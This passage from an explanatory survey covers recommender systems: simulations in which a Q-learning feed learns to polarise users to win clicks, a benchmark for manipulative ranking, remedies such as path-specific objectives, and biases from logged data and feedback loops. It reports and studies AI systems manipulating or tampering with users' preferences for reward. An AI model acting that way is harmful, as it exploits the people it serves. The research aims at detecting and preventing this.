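The recommender did not see these numbers. It saw only how many posts from each source it had shown so far and how many the user had clicked. It learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with one number, *Q*, for each action in each state. The number estimates the total reward that will follow. After each post the algorithm adjusts the entry it has just used:

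$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, *s′* is the new state, α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ was 0.999, so a click near the end counted almost as much as one at the start. The term with the maximum credits a delayed benefit to the post that caused it. If left-wing posts get unusually many clicks after a run of right-wing ones, the entries for those later states go up. The entries for the right-wing posts that led there then go up too, even though few people clicked them.

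Large platforms have far too many states to list in a table, so they would use a neural network instead. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a table because this method provably converges on the best policy. A neural network might have learned a harmless policy only because training had failed to find the best one.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained policy for 10,000 sessions with each type of user. With every type except the centrist, the policy followed the strategy described earlier of polarising partisans first and then showing them posts from their own side. They inferred the tampering from this pattern of recommendations. Retraining produced much the same policy, and the policy treated four new types of user the same way.

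For comparison, they wrote a simple baseline that picked the first ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had the highest click rate so far. It earned a similar total reward. They found this more concerning, since training kept arriving at the tampering policy although a nearly equal alternative existed. It could also be mildly encouraging, because a small penalty on tampering might be enough to make the alternative score higher. The baseline also polarises partisans a little by accident, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side.

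The simulation shows that the incentive to tamper exists when people respond as the simulated users did, and that a standard algorithm will find and use it if it can learn by interacting with them. It cannot show that real feeds polarise anyone, because the polarisation was built in. Nor does it show that a system could learn tampering from passive data, since the agent learned through interaction.

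### Understanding users or prompting them

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark called Mirror to test whether a recommender's extra clicks come from understanding users or from prompting them to click things they did not much want. Mirror first shows each simulated user every item alone, with no history, and records how likely the user is to click it. The items the user is most likely to click are that user's initial favourites. Later, when a recommender is choosing the lists, Mirror measures the click rate and the share of clicks that go to those favourites. If the click rate rises while the favourites' share falls, the extra clicks probably come from prompting.

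One of their examples uses the decoy effect. A traveller can take a fast, expensive train or a slow, cheap bus, and slightly prefers the train. A second bus is then added that is slower and more expensive than the first, with all prices and times shown accurately. Hardly anybody wants the second bus, but it makes the first look better, so more people choose the first.

Zhu and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using a model fitted to real search clicks to simulate users. They generated the training data with two hand-made strategies. One ranked items by initial preference, while the other had full access to the simulated users and picked whichever order would get the most clicks. They then trained ordinary ranking algorithms on an equal mixture of data from the two strategies.

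| Ranking method | Click rate | Share of clicks on initial favourites |
|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 83.8% |
| DeepFM, which scores each item separately | 20.1% | 74.7% |
| SetRank, which considers the whole list | 20.3% | 72.9% |
| Order that gets the most clicks | 23.2% | 55.0% |

The difference between DeepFM and SetRank is too small to be strong evidence. The difference between the two hand-made strategies is much larger, and it shows how far the order of a list can move these simulated users away from their favourites. As more of the training data came from the click-maximising strategy, all the algorithms tended to get more clicks, with a smaller share of them on favourites.

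This result is directly relevant to the sceptic's argument because the ranking algorithms learned some of the manipulation in fixed records without experimenting during training. But that manipulation came from a strategy with unlimited access to the simulated users, so the result doesn't show that an algorithm can discover a harmful tactic in logs that don't already contain one.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test over repeated recommendations, with simulated users fitted to records from a games company. A reinforcement learner trained on those users generated all the training data. Three kinds of model each got more clicks when they took account of what the user had just clicked, and a smaller share of those clicks went to the user's initial favourites. For the model with the largest change, the click rate rose from 45.7% to 49.5% and the favourites' share fell from 69.5% to 61.1%. The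 measured shift in preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.756 to 0.769. Even the strategy that always followed initial preferences produced a shift of 0.65, so most of the shift did not come from pursuing clicks.

The benchmark's definition of manipulation is also open to dispute. Zhu and colleagues count a recommender as manipulative if users' preferences change during the interaction and the change earns the platform more. Carroll and colleagues object to treating any significant change in preference as manipulation, since many changes are good for people. Requiring that the platform profit narrows the definition, but it would still cover a music service that introduces someone to jazz and keeps her as a subscriber. A benchmark would need data on what the listener thinks of the change to separate that case from the angry feed.

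### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to leave the reward unchanged but stop the system from earning it in certain ways. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this to what they call delicate state, meaning any part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method trains the system to ignore any reward it would gain by changing those beliefs, so nobody has to list which ones a news feed should encourage.

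For the angry feed, engineers would first choose a harmless default, such as picking posts at random. Training would then score each action by the clicks it would earn if the reader's mood developed as it would have done under the default:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{clicks} \mid \text{posts follow from } a,\ \text{mood follows from the default}\right]$$

If the reader would have stayed calm under the default, 30 outrage posts score 3 clicks, the same as 30 ordinary posts. The outrage posts lose their advantage because it came entirely from making her angry.

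Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. A robot trained the ordinary way pushes them. If the person's position is treated as delicate during training, the robot takes the long path, but it still uses the short path if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. Likewise, a feed trained this way would have no incentive to anger a calm reader. But if something else had made her angry, it would still show her outrage posts, because those are what she now clicks.

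Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. They compared three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed by default. All three slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to training time. But none stopped the drift completely. Even random recommendations caused some, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

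Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its side effects are also safe, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face many competing influences. But they describe a case in which the content that most interests someone happens to radicalise them, so a system could do harm just by giving people what they like.

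The method is also difficult in practice, because engineers have to draw the right causal diagram and estimate beliefs or moods that they cannot observe directly, and somebody has to decide, on ethical grounds, what counts as delicate. The score is hard to estimate too, because it describes a reader who has seen the outrage posts but has the mood of someone who hasn't, and no such reader exists. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond effects one step ahead, even experiments cannot measure it without further assumptions, so lifting a ban on experiments would not solve this problem.

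### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin object that causal methods of this kind treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. A feed may have the same effect on someone who wants to stay angry about an injustice and someone who wishes she could read the news without losing her temper. These people differ in their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film and wishes she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so he might welcome a recommender that slowly changed his mind.

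Clicks are poor evidence of what users want. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders work against users' considered wishes by design, because they rely on behaviour that corresponds poorly to what people want to want. Someone may watch a video only because it caught her eye, and the record would look the same if she had loved it.

The obvious alternative is to ask users. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn people how a recommendation might change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them reject it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender consider their answers.

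Meta-preferences seem to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender might change meta-preferences instead, so that users come to approve of what it does to them. Platforms also have a reason to ignore some of the answers, since Meta would earn less from a user if it helped her spend less time on Facebook, even if she wanted that. And a company can only warn users if it knows what its recommendations do to them. The logs of the angry feed record posts and clicks, so the company could see this reader's clicks rise from 3 to 8 without learning that she had become angry.

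## How do logs collected without experiments mislead a recommender?

The old policy decided who saw what, usually by predicting who would click, so the people whose responses are in the log are a poor sample of the people a new policy will serve. This causes errors even in a single round of training on a fixed log, and repeated retraining can compound them.

### Selection bias

Suppose a news feed has 1,000 users and one sensational story. The 200 fans of such stories each click it with probability 0.8, and the other 800 users each click it with probability 0.1. If everyone saw the story, about 240 people would click (160 fans and 80 others), so its true click rate is 0.24.

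The old policy identifies fans fairly accurately. It shows the story to 180 fans, who click 144 times, and to 40 others, who click 4 times. The logged click rate is therefore 148 out of 220, or 67%, nearly three times the true rate. Suppose 30% of all users would click an ordinary article. A system that relied on the logged rate would replace that article with the story for everyone, and clicks would fall from 300 to 240.

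Logs collected without experiments can mislead a recommender through selection bias, which arises when whatever determines who gets into the data also affects how they respond. Recommenders produce this bias because they are built to pick people who will respond.

Data from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou show how large the effect can be. For a couple of weeks in 2022, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a pool of about 7,500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, compared the two kinds of display for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video when the recommender picked it and 13% when it was drawn at random. About a quarter of the gap arose because the recommender showed some videos much more often than others. The rest remained when Zhang and colleagues compared recommended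 and random displays of the same video. Much of that probably arose because the recommender showed videos to the right audience, but the two kinds of display may also have differed in time of day or place in the feed.

The ordinary log was more accurate about which categories of video did best. Its ranking by viewing time had a correlation of 0.78 with the ranking from random displays, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44.

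### Weighting by the chance of display

The usual correction is inverse-propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability that a particular user would see the item under the old policy. Each response counts for one divided by that probability:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shown}}\frac{r_i}{p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of users, *rᵢ* is 1 if user *i* clicked and 0 otherwise, and *pᵢ* is that user's propensity. In the example, a fan had a 180 in 200 chance of seeing the story (0.9) and anyone else had a 40 in 800 chance (0.05). The estimate is therefore

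$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{144}{0.9}+\frac{4}{0.05}\right)=\frac{160+80}{1000}=0.24,$$

which is the true rate. The method works because someone with a 5% chance of seeing the story gets into the log one time in 20, and her response then counts 20 times. On average, everybody counts once.

The drawback is that four clicks now stand in for 80. By chance, the 40 others could easily have produced six clicks instead of four, which would have raised the estimate to 0.28. The method also needs roughly correct propensities. If engineers mistakenly thought the others had a 10% chance of seeing the story, the estimate would be 0.20.

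If the old policy never shows the story to the others, the log contains only the 144 clicks from fans. The formula then gives 144/0.9 over 1,000, or 0.16, in effect assuming that the others would never click. A common variant, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, gives 0.80, as though everyone were a fan. The log is consistent with any true rate from 0.16, if none of the others would click, to 0.96, if all of them would.

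Collecting the same kind of data from a hundred times as many users would give a very precise estimate of the fans' click rate but still no information about the other users' rate. To estimate that, engineers would have to show the story to some of those users or make an assumption about them. Gaps like this are harder to avoid when a policy works over many steps, because the log then has to cover whole sequences of recommendations.

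Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this approach into mainstream recommendation research. They compared recommending a film to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases the data show only how people responded to what they got. Statisticians had long used such weights in surveys and medical studies, and Strehl and colleagues had already applied a version to logged advertisements, but Schnabel and colleagues believed they were the first to use them to predict missing ratings. They proved that the estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and all above zero.

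### Ratings missing for a reason

Users partly determine which ratings get logged. As *PUID* (2026) notes, people tend to rate films they like and rarely rate ones they dislike, so a missing rating is weak evidence of dislike. Researchers call such ratings "missing not at random". *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) points out that predicting a missing rating means estimating what someone would think of a film if she were made to watch it. Ratings from people who chose to watch the film don't predict this well.

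Schnabel and colleagues showed how badly this can distort a comparison. They took a standard set of film ratings, used a model to fill in the missing ones so that they had a complete set to treat as true, and then hid about 95% of them, low ratings more often than high ones. They then made two deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films. The first was worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026 for the second. But on the visible ratings its error was only 0.011, against 0.173 for the second, because very few of the one-star ratings it got wrong were visible. A company that relied on the visible ratings would have picked the predictor that recommends films people hate. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

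The method also reduced error on real ratings. In the Yahoo! R3 dataset, 15,400 people rated songs they chose, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs picked at random. A standard model trained on the self-chosen ratings had a mean squared error of 1.891 on the random songs, and weighting cut this to 0.989. In the Coat dataset, 290 paid online workers each rated 24 coats they had browsed in a mock shop and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error less on this dataset, from 1.202 to 1.093.

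Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities for the songs with the help of 5% of the randomised ratings, but for the coats they used only facts about the shoppers and the coats. So the 48% improvement for the songs relied on a small experiment, while the 9% improvement for the coats did not. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Position bias

People are more likely to click things near the top of a page, partly because they never look at the rest. A simple model of this is

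$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{user looks at that position})\times P(\text{click}\mid\text{user looks}).$$

Suppose 30% of the people who look at an article click it. If 90% of users look at the top slot and 20% look at the eighth, the article gets a 27% click rate at the top and 6% in eighth place. A learner that ignores position would treat the 27% rate as evidence of a much better article. The usual correction divides each click by the chance that the user looked at that slot. Click logs don't record where people looked, so engineers have to estimate that chance.

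Position bias adds to the bias from the old policy's choice of who sees each story. Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, warn that estimates can be badly wrong when a log contains both biases. They propose an estimator that weights clicks using both the probability that a person is shown a story and the probability that they look at its slot. These weights can get very large. A click from someone with a 5% chance of being shown the story and a 20% chance of looking at its slot would count 100 times.

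Clicks on the Chinese search engine Baidu were a poor guide to relevance, even after correcting for each result's position on the page. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) tested the standard corrections on Baidu data that include both clicks and experts' judgements of each page's relevance. The corrections did not clearly improve rankings. By the experts' judgements, every model that learned from clicks did worse than BM25, a decades-old keyword-matching formula, even when the model had the BM25 score as an input.

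One possible reason is that the simple model of how users look and click is wrong. *Whole Page Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) also found that a model trained on raw Baidu clicks was not necessarily the worst, and suggested that real users may not browse as the corrections assume. A results page mixes text with videos, pictures and advertisements of different heights, and a large picture halfway down may well get more attention than a line of text above it.

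### Confounding

The correction would not help with the 1,000 users if the old policy had known who the fans were but the engineers hadn't kept this information in the log. Being a fan affects both who saw the story and who clicked it, so it would be a hidden confounder. The engineers could estimate only a single propensity for everyone, 220 in 1,000, or 0.22. The formula would then give 148/0.22 divided by 1,000, or 0.67, which is exactly the raw average.

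Jeunen and London (2023) showed in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* that this problem can make engineers choose the worse of two policies. Their simulation has two items. One yields a reward of 0.7 for everyone, and the other yields 1 for a niche audience and 0 for everyone else. The old policy usually gives each person the item that suits them, but the log doesn't record who belongs to the niche.

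Suppose the niche is 40% of users and the old policy picks the wrong item 5% of the time. Showing everyone the niche item would earn an average reward of 0.4. But in the log, nearly everyone who got it belonged to the niche, so its average reward appears to be 0.38/(0.38 + 0.03), or 0.93. It therefore looks much better than the item with general appeal, although it is actually much worse. With these numbers, the items rank correctly in the log only if the old policy makes mistakes more than about 22% of the time, and mistakes that frequent amount to a crude experiment.

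Jeunen and London also proved that the usual checks on propensities cannot detect the problem. One check tests whether the weights average 1 across all users. In the sensational-story example, 220 displays with a weight of 1/0.22 add up to 1,000, the number of users, so the data pass the check even though the estimate is nearly three times too high.

Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* that routine engineering introduces hidden confounding, even though a company could avoid it by recording everything that went into its old policy. In their main example, a team adds new information about users, such as their age, to its recommender. The next day it decides the information isn't worth the extra complexity, drops it, and retrains the simpler model on the most recent log. But age influenced every recommendation in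 that log, and the simpler model cannot account for it.

In a simulation by Merkov and colleagues, who work at the advertising company Criteo, the click rate fell for a day and then recovered, because each model learned only from the previous day's data. But in an A/B test where one version uses age, the other doesn't, and both learn from a shared log, the damage to the simpler version lasts as long as the test. Giving each version its own log fixes this but leaves each with less data. Merkov and colleagues call the problem pervasive, though simulations cannot show how common it is in practice.

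*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) gives some idea of the size of the errors. It tested four existing methods, including a model with no correction, on partly artificial data made by adding hidden causes of what people saw and hidden causes of how much they liked it to real film ratings. When the two sets of causes were nearly unrelated, the methods' mean squared error was around 1.6. When the correlation was 0.6, all four methods had errors between 3.3 and 3.6.

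### How well do the corrections work?

The fairest way to test a recommender is to train it on an ordinary log and then have it predict how people responded to items chosen for them at random. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) lists three of the few datasets that allow this kind of test, which are Coat, Yahoo! R3 and KuaiRec, a Kuaishou dataset in which users saw nearly every video. Researchers have reused these datasets for years, so some reported progress may apply only to them.

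*Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables* used all three datasets to compare more than 20 earlier corrections, none of which had randomised data to learn from. Each method's score was how often it ranked an item a person liked above one they didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The uncorrected model scored 0.762 on Coat, 0.682 on Yahoo! R3 and 0.835 on KuaiRec. Basic inverse-propensity weighting scored 0.758, 0.690 and 0.836. The best earlier correction on each dataset scored 0.770, 0.704 and 0.842, and the paper's own method added at most about 0.01. These gains are much smaller than the one Schnabel and colleagues reported for Yahoo! R3, partly because ranking items is a different task from predicting their exact ratings.

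Kuaishou's own engineers got more mixed results. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score, calculated for each user and then averaged. The last three methods in the table learned partly from randomised data.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.562 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
| Doubly robust | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.466 |
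| KD-label | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.601 |
| InterD | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.625 |
| ConAlign | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.637 |

Weighting helped on Coat but not on the other two datasets. The doubly robust method, which combines weights with a model's predictions of the missing responses, did worse than chance on KuaiRand, the dataset with Kuaishou's random insertions. The three methods that used some randomised data did clearly better on the two larger datasets, though ConAlign's lead is somewhat less certain because its inventors ran the comparison. As evidence that ordinary logs can still be useful, *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) reports that its method, which learned only from ordinary KuaiRand logs, made better recommendations than its rivals on the random insertions.

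Knowing the propensities exactly doesn't guarantee a good estimate. In a simulation in *When Category Means Move*, Zhang and colleagues gave the formula the exact propensities, some of them very small. The weights became so uneven that the effective sample size was only about 5% of the log's actual size, and a cruder adjustment had less than half the formula's error. Collecting five times as much data per user roughly halved the formula's error. More data helps when a propensity is small, but not when it is zero.

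A little randomisation seems to help much more than clever weighting. The same study used about a week of random insertions to measure how far the ordinary log overstated viewing in each category, then used those measurements to correct the following week's log. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025. *ConAlign* reports that Kuaishou now inserts random videos permanently and trains its recommender partly on the responses. In a live test on 10% of its traffic, daily users rose by 0.069% and viewing became slightly less concentrated in a few categories. Both effects were statistically significant but tiny. A strict ban on experimenting on users would rule out this remedy.

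### When does the bias harm users?

Much of this bias doesn't affect what people see. A recommender mostly needs to put items in order, so if a log overstates the appeal of every video by the same amount, the predictions are less accurate but people still see the same videos. Other errors also lower accuracy and do change the order, but they waste only a little of people's time by showing them a dull video, which they swipe away after two seconds.

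The bias does harm when it changes what people get and the wrong choice has serious consequences for them. A system that relied on the figure of 0.67 would send the sensational story to 800 people who mostly don't want it. That hardly matters if the story is about a film star's divorce, but if it is a frightening and false story about a vaccine, some of them may act on it. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen et al., 2025) warns that hidden confounding can lead to harmful policies in areas such as healthcare, where a treatment may look good only because doctors gave it to healthier patients. The paper's method assumes a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding, calculates how badly each policy could perform within that limit, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

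The policy also depends on how the learner fills gaps in the log. If the others have never seen the story, a cautious learner would not send it to them, whereas one that assumes they resemble the fans would predict a click rate of 0.8 and send it to all of them. The second learner would have adopted a harmful policy by extrapolating badly, without anyone having tested it. People the old policy rarely served are most at risk, because the log contains the least about them.

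But correcting the bias doesn't make a system safe. In the original example, an accurate learner would still find that fans click the story 80% of the time and keep sending it to them, even if it feeds a compulsion. An error can also protect people by accident. When the others never see the story, the formula's wrong answer of 0.16 makes the system less likely to show it to them, which is better for them if the story is harmful.

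## When do recommendations reinforce themselves?

A recommendation reinforces itself when showing an item produces data that lead the next version of the system to show it again. The next log may contain the evidence to correct an error in the first, but the policy that engineers trained on the first log determines what people see next and so limits what the next log can contain.

Some of these feedback loops change only the recorded data, so better data would correct the recommendations. Others also change the reader's tastes, and correcting the data doesn't change them back.

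### Two articles and an unlucky start

Suppose a feed has two articles. Readers click A 50% of the times they see it and B 60%. The system shows each article once, then always shows whichever has the higher click rate so far.

| First display of A | First display of B | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | No click | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | The system shows A for good |
| No click | Click | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | The system shows B for good |
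| Click | Click | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | A tie, which later responses break |
| No click | No click | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | A tie, and the next article to get a click stays for good |

In the first row, A's average can never fall to zero, because its record will always include that first click, so the system never shows B again and B's average stays at zero. The system then loses an average of one click in every ten displays, however many responses it collects. The overall chance of settling on A is higher than 0.2, because if neither article gets a click at first and the system breaks ties at random, A gets the next click about 45% of the time, which adds another 9 percentage points.

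One forced display of B in every hundred would end the lock-in. After 10,000 displays, B would have about 100 extra responses and an average close to 0.6, against about 0.5 for A. The system would probably have switched to B long before then. If B were the worse article by the same margin, the forced displays would lose only one click per thousand displays overall.

A ban on experiments would rule out a schedule like that, but an editor who occasionally put B on the front page because she liked it would break the lock-in just as well. Whether breaking it is good for readers depends on the articles. If B gets more clicks because it is a false health scare, the lock-in protects readers from it, but if A is the health scare, one lucky click keeps it in front of them. The sceptic is therefore right that a system that never explores can miss the harmful item that would get the most clicks, but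 it can also get stuck on a harmful item that isn't the best at getting clicks.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy learner gets stuck in this way. The cause is what they call a decoy, a false account of the readers that is right about the item on display but wrong in ranking that item best. Here, "A gets 50% and B gets 40%" is a decoy. It implies the same click rate for A as the truth does, so showing A more often can't rule it out. If the system knew that the two click rates added up to 110%, there would be no decoy, because learning A's rate would reveal B's.

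Slivkins and colleagues studied a greedy learner that starts with one response per item, in problems with a finite number of possible reward patterns. They proved that the learner has some chance of getting stuck forever if a decoy exists, and that its losses otherwise grow only logarithmically with the number of displays. The chance of getting stuck may be very small, though, and we can't tell from the theorem how often it happens in practice.

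A recommender built on a language model might avoid some of these traps, since it can compare the text of both articles before anyone clicks. But if it wrongly predicts that users will find B dull and never shows it, clicks on A won't correct the mistake. It may also initially favour whatever its training text mentions most, which could give popular items a further advantage. The theorem doesn't show how these effects balance, and Slivkins and colleagues did not test such a recommender.

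People who use AI systems also do some exploring of their own. Someone writing a CV with a chatbot may try two ways of asking, keep the better result and tell others what worked. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models people who each make several choices, see the results of everyone before them, and care only about their own results. Their small experiments can fail to identify the better option, because once the early evidence against an option is bad enough, trying it again isn't worth the effort to any one person. Banihashem and colleagues proved that with two options there is always some chance that people abandon the better one after a limited number of tries, whatever the fixed length of each person's session. The model assumes that people calculate probabilities perfectly, so we can't use it to estimate how often real chatbot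 users settle on the worse option.

Lock-in does less damage when there are many good items. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes "free" exploration in large catalogues, where a greedy learner quickly settles on one of many items that are almost equally good. Users lose little even if the learner misses the best item.

### Loops that change only the records

Popularity can reinforce itself, much as A's first click can. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated this in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), using about a million real film ratings from 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, they trained an algorithm on 80% of the ratings, recommended a list of films to each user, simulated which films people picked, and added an estimated rating for each pick to the data. They tried three algorithms: one that recommended the most popular films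 to everyone, one that matched people with similar ratings, and one that learned to rank films for each user.

Under all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average from round to round. The arithmetic is simple. If the data contain *N* ratings of films with average popularity *P*, and users add *K* ratings of recommended films whose average popularity is higher by θ, the new average is

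$$P+\frac{K\theta}{N+K}.$$

Suppose films in a log of a million ratings have an average popularity of 500, while recommended films average 600. After users add 100,000 ratings of recommended films, the log's average rises to about 509, and the algorithm uses the updated log to make its next recommendations. This example assumes that the algorithm favours popular films in every round.

Users' recorded tastes also drifted from their starting point, and women's drifted more than men's. Women made up 28% of users and gave about a quarter of the ratings, and the mix of genres in their records moved towards that of the whole population. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the users' underlying preferences did not change. But the simulation probably exaggerates the drift, because a film's chance of being picked depended only on its place in the list. A user who hated war films was as likely as anyone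 else to pick a war film at the top of the list, so her choices could never correct the system.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave their simulated users more say. Each of 100 users had fixed tastes and a good but imperfect idea of how much she would enjoy each item. In every round, ten new items arrived and she picked one item she hadn't had before. Her choice depended on her expected enjoyment multiplied by a weight for the item's position, *n*:

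$$\text{weight}=n^{-0.8}.$$

The top item has a weight of 1 and the tenth 0.16, so she would choose the tenth over the first only if she expected to enjoy it more than six times as much. These weights strongly favour the top of the list, though the researchers report that other weights gave similar results.

The researchers compared four ordinary kinds of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal system given everyone's true tastes. In one version, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. The researchers ran every simulation ten times and averaged the results.

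To measure homogenisation, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and had five in common, they would score 5/15, or a third. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should enjoy similar things. The researchers therefore compared the scores with those under the ideal system.

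After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal, and it kept rising without people enjoying their choices correspondingly more. The users who enjoyed their choices least tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced homogenisation and increased enjoyment, which suggests that much of the problem was in the recorded data.

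*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, cites several other simulations with similar results, in which popular items became more popular and unpopular ones less so. None of these results shows how strong the effect is among real users.

### Loops that also change users

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) studies a loop in which seeing an item changes how much a person likes it. The paper represents a user's interest in an item as a number μ, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. Her interest is degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. The degeneracy is weak if her interest keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between, and strong if it heads towards an extreme and never returns.

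They proved that if the system keeps showing an item, weak degeneracy is certain when there is some threshold above which the user's interest in the item always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. (The theorem also needs a technical condition on how smoothly those chances vary.) Strong degeneracy is certain if, in addition, each change is limited in size and already extreme interest tends to grow more extreme by at least some minimum amount. These conditions are mathematically mild, but whether people meet them is an empirical question; someone who gets bored of chess videos after the twentieth one, for example, does not meet them.

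Their simulation had one user and 100 items, of which she saw five at a time for 5,000 steps. Her chance of clicking an item was

$$P(\text{click})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}},$$

and each click or failure to click moved μ by a small amount that varied from item to item, up to 0.01. Take an item where a click adds 0.01 and no click subtracts 0.01. If μ starts at 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises more often than it falls. Ignoring chance fluctuations, she would click about 83% of the time after 100 displays and 99% after 500.

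Jiang and colleagues compared how quickly five recommenders made a user's interests extreme. The fastest had information on which items would reinforce themselves most. The second fastest had the user's exact current interests and showed her favourite items. Two standard bandit algorithms came next. Random recommendations were by far the slowest, though they also changed her interests a little. Under every method except the random one, her strongest interests and most of what she saw quickly narrowed to the same five items.

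The second of those recommenders is directly relevant to the sceptic's argument because it never explored or planned, yet it still drove the user's interests to extremes by giving her what she already liked. Real systems don't have exact information about users' interests, but training is supposed to make their estimates more accurate.

A little exploration, in the form of random noise added to this recommender, made the user's interests change faster, because the recommender sometimes found items that reinforced themselves more strongly than her original favourites. Adding more noise slowed the change. A ban on experiments could therefore help or hurt such a user, depending on how much exploration it prevented.

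Adding new items helped more reliably. When the catalogue grew at a constant rate, both bandit algorithms stopped driving her interests to extremes, because they spread the displays over more items. The recommender that knew her interests still drove them to extremes at every growth rate tested. A news site publishes new articles every hour, but they may not count as new items if most of them cover the same story.

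*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, from Facebook's research site, reaches a similar conclusion for recommenders that learn hidden traits of users and items. As people's preferences drift towards what the system recommends, it adapts and recommends more of the same. This work also relies on theory and simulation. Both models assume that exposure changes taste, so they can show what would follow if it does, but they can't test whether it does.

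### A stable outcome may be a bad one

Repeated retraining sometimes converges, and engineers may take that as a sign that the system has learned what users want. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict, and worked out what it means for retraining to converge.

Suppose that a fifth of a reader's clicks would go to politics if her feed contained none, and that this share rises to 0.2 + 0.6*s* when politics makes up a share *s* of the feed. Each time engineers retrain the system, it sets *s* to the share of her clicks that most recently went to politics. If the feed starts at 20% politics, the next four versions show 32%, 39%, 44% and 46%, and the share approaches 50%. At 50%, half of her clicks go to politics, so retraining changes nothing. The system's predictions are then perfectly accurate, and checking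 their accuracy would not reveal that the system had changed her.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a policy performatively stable. If D(θ) stands for the data that people produce under a policy θ, and ℓ is the loss that training tries to reduce, then a stable policy satisfies

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

In words, it is the best policy for the data that it produces itself. A performatively optimal policy takes account of how the data would change if the policy changed:

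$$\theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Retraining is guaranteed to converge on a stable policy if the loss meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the policy. In the example, the response is 0.6, so each version closes 40% of the remaining gap to the stable policy. With a response of 1.2, the politics share would grow until it filled the feed.

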